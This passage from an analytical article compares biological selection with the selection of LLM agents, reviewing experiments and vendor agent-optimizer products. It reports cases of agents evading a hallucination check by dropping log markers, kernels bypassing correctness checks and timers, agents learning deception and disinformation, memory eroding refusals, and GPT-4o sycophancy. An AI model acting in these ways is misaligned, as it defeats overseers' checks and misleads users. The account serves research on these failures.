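| 15 °C, total lipid | +6% | +13% |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. With only four lines for each treatment at each temperature, the experiment could have missed a real difference in lipid at 25 °C. Lu and colleagues conclude that natural selection inside the flasks dominated. Whichever flasks the researchers picked, cells that divided faster made up more of each flask by the next transfer. All the flasks also descended from a single isolate, so at first there were almost no inherited differences between them to select.

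The relationship between cell number and lipid per cell depended on temperature. The evolved algae had more cells at both 15 °C and 25 °C, but each cell had about 36 per cent less lipid at 15 °C and about twice as much at 25 °C. Similarly, a company could find that speed and quality rise together on simple tickets but that one falls as the other rises on difficult ones.

A rising count of closed tickets is equally ambiguous. The vendor may have improved the underlying model, customers may have started asking easier questions, or the agents may have built up useful memories on the job, much as the microbes adapted to the food. Any of these would raise the count even if the company chose its agents at random. A company that credited its promotion routine might select more strongly, and would then get more side effects with little benefit. A fall in quality may also have causes other than selection.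 Pilgrim and colleagues could separate the effects of selection from these other causes by using a neutral control, a population replaced at random.

### What carries over to fleets of agents

A chick gets half its genes from each parent, so over several generations a breeder can separate a useful gene from a harmful one inherited with it. An agent's copy keeps even the prompt lines that had nothing to do with its high score, so unrelated traits could spread more easily among agents than among hens. But a company can delete a single line from a prompt or restore last year's version exactly, which a poultry breeder cannot do with a hen.

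Luck has more influence in small populations. McDonald gives the rule that selection is ineffective when an advantage is smaller than one divided by the population size. In a department of 20 agents, a configuration would need to leave at least 5 per cent more descendants than its rivals for selection to be effective. Smaller benefits would often disappear by chance, and harmless or harmful quirks could spread the same way. A single department is therefore much like Li and colleagues' grasshopper colonies, where some of the changes may have been accidental.

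The number of rounds is less of an obstacle. Muir's hens had made most of their gain in survival by the third generation, and three rounds would take the customer-service company three months. The yeast needed about 60 rounds, which took 30 days because the machine sorted them twice a day. The company would need five years to match that with monthly rounds, or two months with nightly ones. How fast agents change also depends on how much they differ to begin with. Twenty agents built from one template would start with little inherited variation, like the algae from a single isolate, and would change slowly until editors introduced differences that the script could select.

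The physical reasons for side effects in animals mostly don't apply to agents. A dairy cow can't put the same energy into both milk and a calf. An agent has no metabolism and faces a similar conflict only where something limits it, such as a cap on tokens per ticket. Under such a cap, the more tokens an agent uses to check a fix, the fewer it has for the reply. The other traits that change along with an agent's score depend on the language model and the wording of the prompt, so finding them requires experiments on agents.

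## Experiments that select among language-model agents

Agents are in some ways easier to experiment on than hens, because researchers can copy a prompt exactly, give every population the same tasks and read the text that the agents inherit. But few experiments test selection alone. In most work on agent "evolution", the agents see their results and change their own behaviour, which makes it hard to separate the effects of selection from those of learning.

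### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market most closely resembles the customer-service company's routine. When agents had to pay for tokens, their token use fell by about half, as expected. Their accuracy, which the market neither rewarded nor penalised, also fell, by nearly three-quarters.

Each agent's initial prompt was a reworded version of the same two sentences, which described an assistant for an arithmetic service and instructed it to submit its answer with a tool. Every round, all 20 agents received the same problem: multiply two five-digit numbers, then subtract the product of two others. Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer and tokens were free. In the other, each output token cost 1 unit and there were no fines.

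The program based each bankrupt agent's replacement on one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random. The researchers ran each market ten times, in runs of 25 rounds.

Under these rules, an agent avoids losing money if it gets at least 80 per cent of its answers right in the market with fines, or uses no more than 100 tokens per answer in the market with token charges. At the start, the average agent got 37 per cent right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so it lost slightly more than 200 units a round in either market and could expect to go bankrupt in the fifth round. The two markets therefore began with similar pressure to change.

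By the last round, average accuracy had risen to 94 per cent in the market with fines and fallen to 10 per cent in the market with token charges. Every run with fines ended with accuracy and token use at least as high as in any run with token charges.

The agents and the model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the payment rules or the results, so no agent could have planned to save money or noticed that brief answers were profitable.

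An organisation that bought its answers in the second market and tracked only its spending would have seen the cost per answer nearly halve without noticing that nine in ten answers had become wrong. That market replaced only about two agents a round, or 50 in a whole run, which is as many as the customer-service company replaces in about a year.

### What the neutral population adds

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran ten neutral populations, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors. These agents had no money to gain or lose. Their average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, and their token use from 310 to 383.

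Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 12 tests they ran, although the change in accuracy would have been significant without the adjustment. They could not rule out that the rewriting model tends to make prompts more elaborate, and that agents with elaborate prompts show more of their working.

This possibility affects how strong each market's influence appears. Compared with the starting population, fines seem to have had the larger effect, raising accuracy by 57 points while token charges lowered it by 27. Compared with the neutral population's final accuracy, fines added only 27 points and token charges took away 57. The second comparison is better because the rewriting model worked in all three conditions. It may understate the effect of fines, though, because the market with fines replaced fewer than one agent a round, and its prompts were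 therefore rewritten less than the neutral population's.

In the market with fines, token use rose significantly, from 312 to 443, but it did not end significantly higher than in the neutral population. The researchers therefore attribute only the other three changes to selection. Without the neutral population as a control, the increase could easily have been mistaken for an effect of selection for careful work.

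### Why accuracy fell

Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral populations, so selection did not create it. Language models get more multi-step arithmetic right when they write out the steps. The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent that wrote less did less of the calculation. The fall in accuracy was a correlated response to selection for brevity.

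By the final rounds, prompts in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Anyone who read a few of the terse prompts could have guessed why the answers were wrong. A harmful change to a long customer-service prompt might be much harder to spot, particularly if the change was a deleted line.

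Selection also reduced the variety of prompts. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. Across all ten, the largest lineage made up an average of 93 per cent of the final population, compared with 47 per cent in the market with fines and 32 per cent in the neutral populations. Some lineages disappear by chance, and the neutral populations kept an average of only 6.7 of their 20 founding lineages, but none ended with just one. When a single lineage takes over, any other quirk in the founder's prompt can spread to the whole population unless later rewriting removes it.

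The experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one kind of problem. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that brevity and accuracy conflict there, so the result shows that such a response can happen, but not how often it would. They also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. Each market priced only one trait, whereas most organisations would penalise both wrong answers and high bills, and the researchers suggest testing that combination next. A buyer who checked even a few answers would have noticed a 90 per cent error rate.

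The choice of model may matter a good deal. Pilgrim and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents repeatedly decided how much to donate to one another. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5, and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The agents knew the rules and could work out strategies, and the experiment had no comparison population in which survival was independent of score. The differences could therefore come from how each model reasons or rewrites advice, as well as from selection.

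### Selecting simulated employees

In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied selection to an agent's simulated supervisors instead of the agent. Each supervisor, called an "employee", was a language model playing a software developer. It asked a coding agent to fix a bug, read the agent's replies and decided when to stop. The employees' profiles covered 11 habits, such as giving examples, checking facts and asking for revisions.

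Two simulated firms each started with 12 employees and gave every employee 20 tasks per period. After each of five periods, the firm replaced the three lowest scorers with copies of the three highest. Each copy had a one-in-five chance of having one habit reversed. One firm scored employees by the average number of tokens they used per task, and the other by the number of faults they repaired per dollar of computing cost, with a small bonus for short repairs. Tests hidden from both the employee and the agent determined whether a repair worked.

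| | Firm scoring tokens | Firm scoring repairs per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Value of repairs, average per period | $7,802 | $8,229 |
| Cost, average per period | $21,044 | $5,623 |
| Profit in first period | −$6,917 | $2,141 |
| Profit in last period | −$15,778 | $3,826 |
| Rank correlation of score with value per dollar | −0.46 | +0.44 |

The correlations in the last row are the most useful figures for judging the two scores. In the firm that scored tokens, employees who ranked high tended to deliver less value per dollar spent. When a score is negatively correlated with the intended quality in this way, selecting on the score lowers that quality. Few studies of agents report the correlation between score and value, although a company could calculate it whenever it has an independent measure of value.

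The difference in profit is weaker evidence about selection, because the firms also gave their employees opposite instructions. One told them to keep the conversation going and to treat more conversation as winning, and the other told them to get a correct repair at the lowest cost. The firms' profits already differed by about $9,100 in the first period, before either had replaced anyone, and by about $19,600 in the last, so nearly half of the final difference was there from the start.

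Selection may have produced some of the increase, but employees also revised their tactics after seeing their results. Each score was used in only one firm, and no firm replaced employees at random. Copying also introduced little variation. Of the 12 replacements who worked in each firm, only two or three on average would have had a reversed habit, so selection could mainly change the proportions of the original 12 profiles. Descendants of the employees who gave examples or supplied missing context spread in the firm that scored repairs and disappeared from the other. This difference could be partly luck in groups this small.

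The dollar amounts also depend on assumptions. Xu and colleagues priced supervision at $80 an hour. They assumed at least 15 minutes per attempt and more for employees who used more tokens, which automatically made long conversations expensive.

The better score, repairs per dollar, is still flawed because it counts every repair equally, although the assumed value of a repair ranged from $16 to $640. In separate runs without selection, employees told to economise repaired 25 per cent of the hardest faults, compared with 40 per cent for employees told to use more tokens. Some of those told to economise accepted a faulty repair that one more question would have exposed. A firm that selected on repairs per dollar for long enough might lose the employees who persist with difficult work.

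### When a language model writes the variants

The model that rewrote the arithmetic prompts was not shown any results, but engineers who evolve agents deliberately usually give a language model the results of earlier versions before it writes the next one. This makes useful changes more likely, but it can also produce loopholes that rewriting without the results would seldom produce.

A well-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed to breed coding agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

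The system starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Low scorers stay in the archive and keep some chance of becoming parents, so the system promotes agents but hardly ever retires one. The weights of the underlying language model do not change.

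After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of faults from real software projects. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Much of this was real improvement. The agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent bred on Polyglot itself. The agent bred on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench. It scored 24.5 per cent, 4.5 points above the original agent, while breeding on SWE-bench had added 30 points. Some of the improvements evidently suited one kind of task better than another.

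Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove a fault through selection. In very long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote a convincing record of passing tests that it had never run. The researchers scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. They checked for markers that the software added to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

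One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried various remedies, such as deleting invented results from the agent's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it still had the fault. It had changed its records to a format that left out the markers the check looked for, so the check did not detect the fault.

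The agent had been told not to change the markers. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which makes it look like tidying, much like the edit that removed a line from the customer-service prompt. The code alone isn't enough to tell whether the model meant to defeat the check. Either way, any routine that copies the top scorer would have copied this agent instead of the one that had made real progress. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because they found that such cases occurred more often when the agents could see it.

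According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead chooses parents by how productive an agent's whole branch of the family tree is. This measure reflects an agent's ability to produce good successors, which determines long-run success in Harris's model. It would not by itself solve the problem of the missing markers, because a branch that had disabled the check would score very well in every generation.

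### The AI CUDA Engineer

A similar problem became public in February 2025, when Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer. This system used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do intensive calculations on graphics chips. Sakana said it had found kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions.

An outside user then examined some of the kernels and found that a flaw in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported. Sakana acknowledged the flaw. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

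The company's researchers later measured how much such problems can distort results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 tasks from a widely used benchmark. The average kernel appeared to be 3.13 times as fast as the standard version, but only 1.49 times as fast when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Loopholes had made some kernels seem 50 to 120 times faster.

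Many of the flaws were ordinary weaknesses in the tests. Some tasks compared the new kernel with a needlessly slow original. In others, the correct output hardly varied, so a kernel could skip most of the work and still produce output close enough to pass. The benchmark also tested each kernel on only one input size and shape.

The search's design helps explain how a few false results can have a large effect. In each round, language models write eight new kernels after seeing up to five earlier ones that passed the correctness test, arranged from slowest to fastest. Other language models then screen the new kernels, and the four most promising run on a real chip. A kernel that passes because of a flaw counts as correct, and its false speed can make it the best example the models see in the next round. The loophole can then spread through imitation as well as copying.

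Lange and colleagues responded with a new benchmark that varies the inputs and measures speed in several ways. The problem has continued elsewhere, and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports agents that bypassed the timing of their code or exploited the way the timer repeated each test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls such behaviour a central failure mode of systems that improve code through repeated testing.

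These cases resemble the faulty repairs in earlier digital evolution, but the variation has a different source. GenProg changed programs at random, whereas these language models were instructed to make code faster and were shown which attempts had succeeded. Some of the loopholes may therefore have come from a model's search for an easy way to meet its instructions. Selection then occurs when the system keeps the result and builds on it.

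### Agents that learn from their results

In three frequently cited studies, agents or models became more deceptive or less safe as they adapted to feedback. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two of them as related work. All three are relevant to a company that lets its agents learn while they work, but none involved a population in which some agents were copied and others removed.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and schedule. The model GPT-4o played both the client, which chose a winner based on what the agents told it, and an auditor, which compared the agents' claims with their private descriptions. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

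When nobody had mentioned deception to them, agents built on GPT-5 won 6 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and 48 per cent after it. The share of their turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Both figures rose for all six models tested. In their reflections, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception in 80 per cent of turns.

However, the agents were already deceptive before they adapted. Depending on the model, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions at the start and in 90 to 98 per cent afterwards. Contracts won grew far more than deception did, so the agents probably also learned to write better bids.

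The results for agents told to reflect on how to win honestly are mixed. Gemini agents with this instruction won every contract. Compared with agents without it, they were deceptive in a smaller share of their turns, about 40 per cent, but made more false claims per session. The researchers interpret the higher number as greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Their argument that deceptive strategies transfer well has better support. In nine new scenarios, Qwen agents that had practised deception won every contract, while those that had practised honesty won 67 per cent.

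Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means a strategy that a rare alternative cannot displace once it is common. Testing for this requires a population in which strategies compete and spread, which a single rewrite by one agent can't provide.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters compared two messages at a time. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority preferred and, in one version of the method, also on the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

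In the most quoted result, one model's 7.5 per cent gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which is a serious increase, though the great majority still contained none. On the same task, the other model's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

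Some of the paper's headline comparisons mix results from different models. For example, it pairs one model's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with another's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. In the model with that gain in votes, the disinformation rate rose from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent, an increase of about a quarter. The general pattern still holds, and the gain in persuasiveness extended to real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons, participants said they would be more likely to buy after reading the trained model's pitch than after reading the original's.

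This method selects among the outputs of one model, keeping the preferred message and discarding the other, and uses the preferred messages to change that model's weights. The agents that compete at the end are versions of the same model from before and after training, and no agent leaves more copies than another.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through training, memory, new tools or changes to their working procedures. One coding agent spent three rounds on programming tasks and stored summaries of the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its memory, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent before. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although its weights had not changed.

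Another of their examples is close to the customer-service company. An agent whose memory contains past conversations in which refunds led to good ratings begins to offer refunds that customers haven't asked for. In 40 cases with similar histories that the researchers wrote by hand, leading models chose the action with the best record over the interests of the customer or the company more than 60 per cent of the time. The agent is drawing a conclusion from its own experience and would do so even if the company never copied or retired any agents, so selection plays no part in this.

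### Which designs isolate selection

To isolate the effect of selection, an experiment must hide the results from the agents and from whoever writes the variants. It must also include a comparison population that is copied and rewritten in the same way, but without regard to score. Of the experiments compared here, only the arithmetic market meets both conditions.

| Study | What changes | Does it copy and remove agents? | Who can use the results? | Random-replacement control? |
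|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Mix of prompts | Yes | Only the selection program | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Mix of employees and their tactics | Yes | Employees and the selection program | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents' code | Copies, but seldom removes | The agent writing the next version | No |
| Lange and colleagues | Kernels | No, it selects kernels | The models writing new kernels | No |
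| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | No | The agent itself | No |
| El and Zou | One model's weights | No | The training procedure | No |
| Shao and colleagues | An agent's memory, weights, tools or procedures | No | The agent itself | No |

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparison versions of their system. In one, the original agent wrote every new agent, and in the other, each new agent came from the latest working one. Both did worse than the full system, which shows that self-modification and the archive were useful. Neither version picked parents from the archive at random, so the comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from favouring high scorers.

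When a harmful habit comes from learning rather than selection, a company may be able to prevent it by limiting what the agents can see or remember. Hiding the checking code made cheating less common in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and an agent with no record of past refunds cannot conclude that refunds earn good ratings. In the arithmetic market, there was no information left to withhold from the agents, and accuracy still collapsed. The remedy there would have been to charge for wrong answers too, or to stop copying agents according to profit.

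A company could test whether learning or selection is lowering quality by running four groups of agents on similar work. Two groups would keep their memories and two would start each day without them. Within each pair, the company would replace agents by score in one group and at random in the other. If quality fell only in the groups that kept their memories, learning would be the likely cause. If it fell only in the groups where agents were replaced by score, the cause would be selection.

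Learning and selection could also reinforce each other, in which case quality might fall most in the group that had both. Suppose the company scores agents by customer ratings and copies their memories along with their prompts. An agent that has learned to give away refunds would earn high ratings and be promoted, and its copies would start work with the same memories. Learning would produce this habit in a few weeks, whereas random edits might take years, and selection would then spread it through the department. The simulated firms combined learning with selection in roughly this way, but without the other three groups we cannot tell how much each contributed.

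## How deployed agents are chosen in practice, and recorded failures

Software vendors now sell most of the customer-service company's monthly routine as a product. Since spring 2026, companies that run agents on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services have been able to buy software that reads the agents' records, writes new configurations and scores them. A person usually has to approve the winner before it goes into service, but at least one Microsoft product leaves out that step.

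### Microsoft's agent optimizer

Microsoft Foundry is a service for building and running agents. Its optimizer searches for a better configuration of one agent at a time. According to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)*, it can change the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the underlying model and, for some agents, its skills. The company using the optimizer chooses the test tasks and the evaluators, which are automatic graders.

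A separate language model, called the reflector, reads the records of tasks on which the agent scored badly, reasons about the cause and writes variants to fix it. Each variant attempts the same tasks as the current version and is scored by the same evaluators. A developer compares the scores and the wording, then approves or rejects the winning variant. An approved variant takes over all the agent's work, and the company can restore the old version if the new one performs poorly.

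Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives the example of an agent that approves business travel. The agent approved a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's sign-off because it never called the tool that checks the department's budget. After a developer added a rule about costs, the agent referred every emergency trip to a person. The optimizer's winning version instead specified a spending threshold and a sequence for escalating decisions.

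Microsoft found that a stronger reflector improved the results more than any other single change, including a better model for the agent. The reflector works from the results, unlike the rewriting model in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, so it may find loopholes as well as repairs. Microsoft has seen it propose fixes that passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on other inputs, and says this is why it requires a developer's approval.

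That approval protects against some changes. A developer who compares two versions of a prompt will probably notice if the line about checking the fix has disappeared. Approval is less likely to catch an added sentence that looks sensible and causes trouble only with customers whom the test tasks don't represent.

A company can generate the test with one command, which turns a one-paragraph description of the agent's job into tasks and a scoring rubric. If a developer uses this option and routinely approves the top candidate, that description is their only contribution to defining good work. Microsoft advises companies to refine the generated tasks and rubric with real data, because the optimizer can't produce anything better than the evaluators can detect.

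### Running the optimizer on a schedule

Each run selects one candidate, and selection accumulates across releases when that candidate becomes the starting point for the next run. In November 2026, Microsoft published instructions for setting this up. A timer or an alert starts each cycle, and the software collects recent scores from live conversations. If quality has dropped or a review is due, it samples conversations for people to label and passes the labeled conversations to the optimizer. It then submits the chosen candidate to an engineer and tests it on held-out tasks. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new baseline.

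The instructions are meant to prevent several mistakes that biologists have made with selected populations. Before starting a run, the team should check whether the score fell because a tool broke, customers began asking for different things, or someone changed the grader. A team that wants to cut costs must also set a minimum quality for every candidate. The market that charged for tokens had no such minimum, and its agents became cheap to run but gave wrong answers.

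A newer feature starts from recurring faults in past conversations. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* explains that the software first replays those conversations with the unchanged agent. If a fault no longer occurs, the software doesn't credit a new prompt with fixing it. The replay works like a small control group for the edit, but it can't separate the effects of selection over many rounds from those of other changes over the same period.

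The same article describes two limits. When there are too few conversations to set some aside, the software may test a candidate on the same failures that prompted the edit, and Microsoft warns that success is then weak evidence of how the candidate will handle new conversations. The tests also run the agent's real tools, so even a candidate that loses can alter the company's database during testing.

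It is unclear how many companies run such a loop. In its August documentation, Microsoft advises against using the optimizer for production work, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported in November that it was still in preview.

### Selection on live customers

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a similar service that also compares versions on live customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) describes software that reads an agent's records and recommends new system prompts and tool descriptions. A company using the service first tests a recommendation on prepared cases. It can then run an A/B test, which sends some customers to the current version and the rest to the new one.

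AWS's *A/B testing* describes a service that assigns each session to one version and keeps it there. Evaluators score every session, and the service reports whether the difference is statistically significant. A person then runs a command to promote the new version. According to an earlier edition of the page, the losing version is retired by sending all traffic to the winner.

Testing on live traffic prevents an agent from doing well merely because the test cases were unusual, but it doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If the evaluators reward closing tickets, an agent that closes more of them by skipping its checks will reliably win an A/B test. The monitoring company Datadog has added a comparable live-testing feature, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

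Microsoft's business software goes further and promotes the winner without human approval. Microsoft's *Power Apps MCP server introduces closed-loop learning for enterprise agents* describes an agent that copies details from documents such as invoices into a company's records. When users correct an entry, the system stores the correction in the agent's memory. From time to time, an evolutionary search turns the stored corrections into general rules and writes them into a candidate prompt.

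The system then scores the candidate in the background, on the same documents, while users continue to see the current prompt's results. Once a statistical test shows that the candidate is better, it becomes the baseline for every later request, and the cycle can begin again.

Microsoft tested the search before release on 100 invoices from the UK Electoral Commission. Over ten runs, a standard measure of accuracy rose from 66.4 to 74.6 per cent. Much of the improvement came from learning the organisation's conventions. For example, the agent's accuracy on countries rose from 11 to 78 per cent once it learned to write their names in full. The Commission would want these changes, so the score was a good guide here.

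This test counted an entry as correct if the user had saved it without edits. That is a close measure of the intended quality as long as users read what they save. A tired clerk will fill in a blank total but may accept a wrong one that looks plausible, in which case a prompt that produces plausible errors would outscore one that leaves doubtful fields empty. Nothing in Microsoft's results suggests that this has happened, but they come from a simulation on past invoices. A live system could gradually select for prompts that produce plausible errors if users became less careful as the agent improved.

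Companies may also use weak scores to save money. In *Agents That Improve Over Time*, the Microsoft researcher Victor Dibia notes that most of the expense of an optimisation run comes from evaluating candidates rather than generating them. A company that wants to frequently run the loop can therefore save the most by using cheaper graders. Dibia recommends human review of candidates and a gradual release of the winners.

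### What practitioners report

Most companies were choosing agents much less automatically when researchers last asked in detail. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems already in service or in a pilot.

Of these systems, 79 per cent relied on prompts that people wrote by hand, 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation, and only 8 per cent served other software rather than people. This human involvement is reassuring, because employees who use an agent every day can notice faults that a score would miss. Three-quarters of teams improved their agents through A/B tests or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks, but a team is still selecting if it repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps whichever version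 does better.

In the same survey, 80 per cent of practitioners with deployed agents wanted higher productivity and 72 per cent wanted to save hours of human work, but only 12 per cent mentioned reducing risk. Teams commonly measured productivity by the time a task took. Pan and colleagues point out that benefits such as lower risk take much longer to confirm, so a monthly routine would tend to leave them out of the score.

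One finding from the interviews suggests that configurations adapt to their surroundings. Some teams kept old language models running because newer ones broke their agents, whose prompts and tests had come to depend on the quirks of a particular model. Upgrading the model can therefore harm a carefully tuned agent even if it improves most others.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and say that readers shouldn't treat the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. They also finished collecting data before Microsoft and Amazon released their optimizers, so the share of handwritten prompts has probably fallen since.

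### A survey that swung by 19 points in a month

In an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 56 per cent of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the figure was 75 per cent in July.

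| Answer in August | All 140 respondents | Those deploying autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Don't deploy autonomous agents | 16% | – |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |

About 118 of the 140 respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. If the July sample was of similar size, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 19 points. Plumb also checked whether a change in respondents' jobs could explain the fall. More of them made final purchasing decisions in August than in July, but the figure fell within that group too, from 88 to 61 per cent. Plumb concludes that the shift within the surveyed organisations was meaningful.

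A difference between the two groups of companies seems more likely. Each survey drew on a separate set of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Between July and August, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31 to 59 per cent. Large companies seldom adopt software that quickly, let alone in the same month that they abandon plans to rely on it. Comparing people with the same job title doesn't correct for differences between their employers' businesses.

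The two accounts of the survey question also differ. Plumb introduces it as a question about agents that deploy code or system changes without human approval. An earlier VentureBeat article, republished by Machine Learning Times, describes the practice as deploying changes to the agents based on automated evaluation alone, and puts the share allowing or working towards it at two-thirds. Only the second description is about promotion, since an agent can deploy code changes while its own configuration stays the same.

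The most useful figure for present practice is therefore the 27 per cent who already allow some unreviewed changes, though even that may include both kinds. It is more stable than the headline figure because it leaves out plans, which respondents can revise without changing what they do.

In the August survey, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. In the earlier wave, half reported such a failure, and the most common complaint about evaluations was that they didn't match real outcomes. These failures show that passing a test is weak evidence of quality, but they aren't evidence that selection made anything worse, since an agent that nobody had selected could fail in the same way.

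### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind involved a model rather than an agent configuration. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. It explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

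The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI had tried several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

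The selection happened afterwards, when OpenAI chose between the new version and the old one. The new version's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

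The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, and the new reward had trained the model partly on that approval. A model that had learned to please people would likely pass. OpenAI set aside the expert testers' impressions, which were the only evidence in the process that did not come from the same kind of measurement.

Selection therefore let through a fault that it had not created. OpenAI chose a new version over the existing one, then restored the earlier version after three days. It said that it would in future treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good.

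OpenAI's account doesn't show whether milder sycophancy had been building up before then, because it contains no measurements of sycophancy in the successive versions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the previous May, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. If users' preferences had helped get each update chosen, sycophancy could have grown a little every time.

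### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Users' preferences also determine the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A high rank attracts press coverage and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

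"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that the leaderboard site Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month or so before it released its Llama 4 models. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from extensive private testing.

This practice can raise a published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose luck moves each variant's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, and that excess would disappear in a fresh test. If the variants really differ, the developer also picks the one that suits the voters best. That advantage lasts, whether it comes from better answers or only from a friendlier style.

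A model that ranks highly may differ from the one people get, because the site did not guarantee that the two matched. The Llama 4 entry that first drew attention for its high rank was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download.

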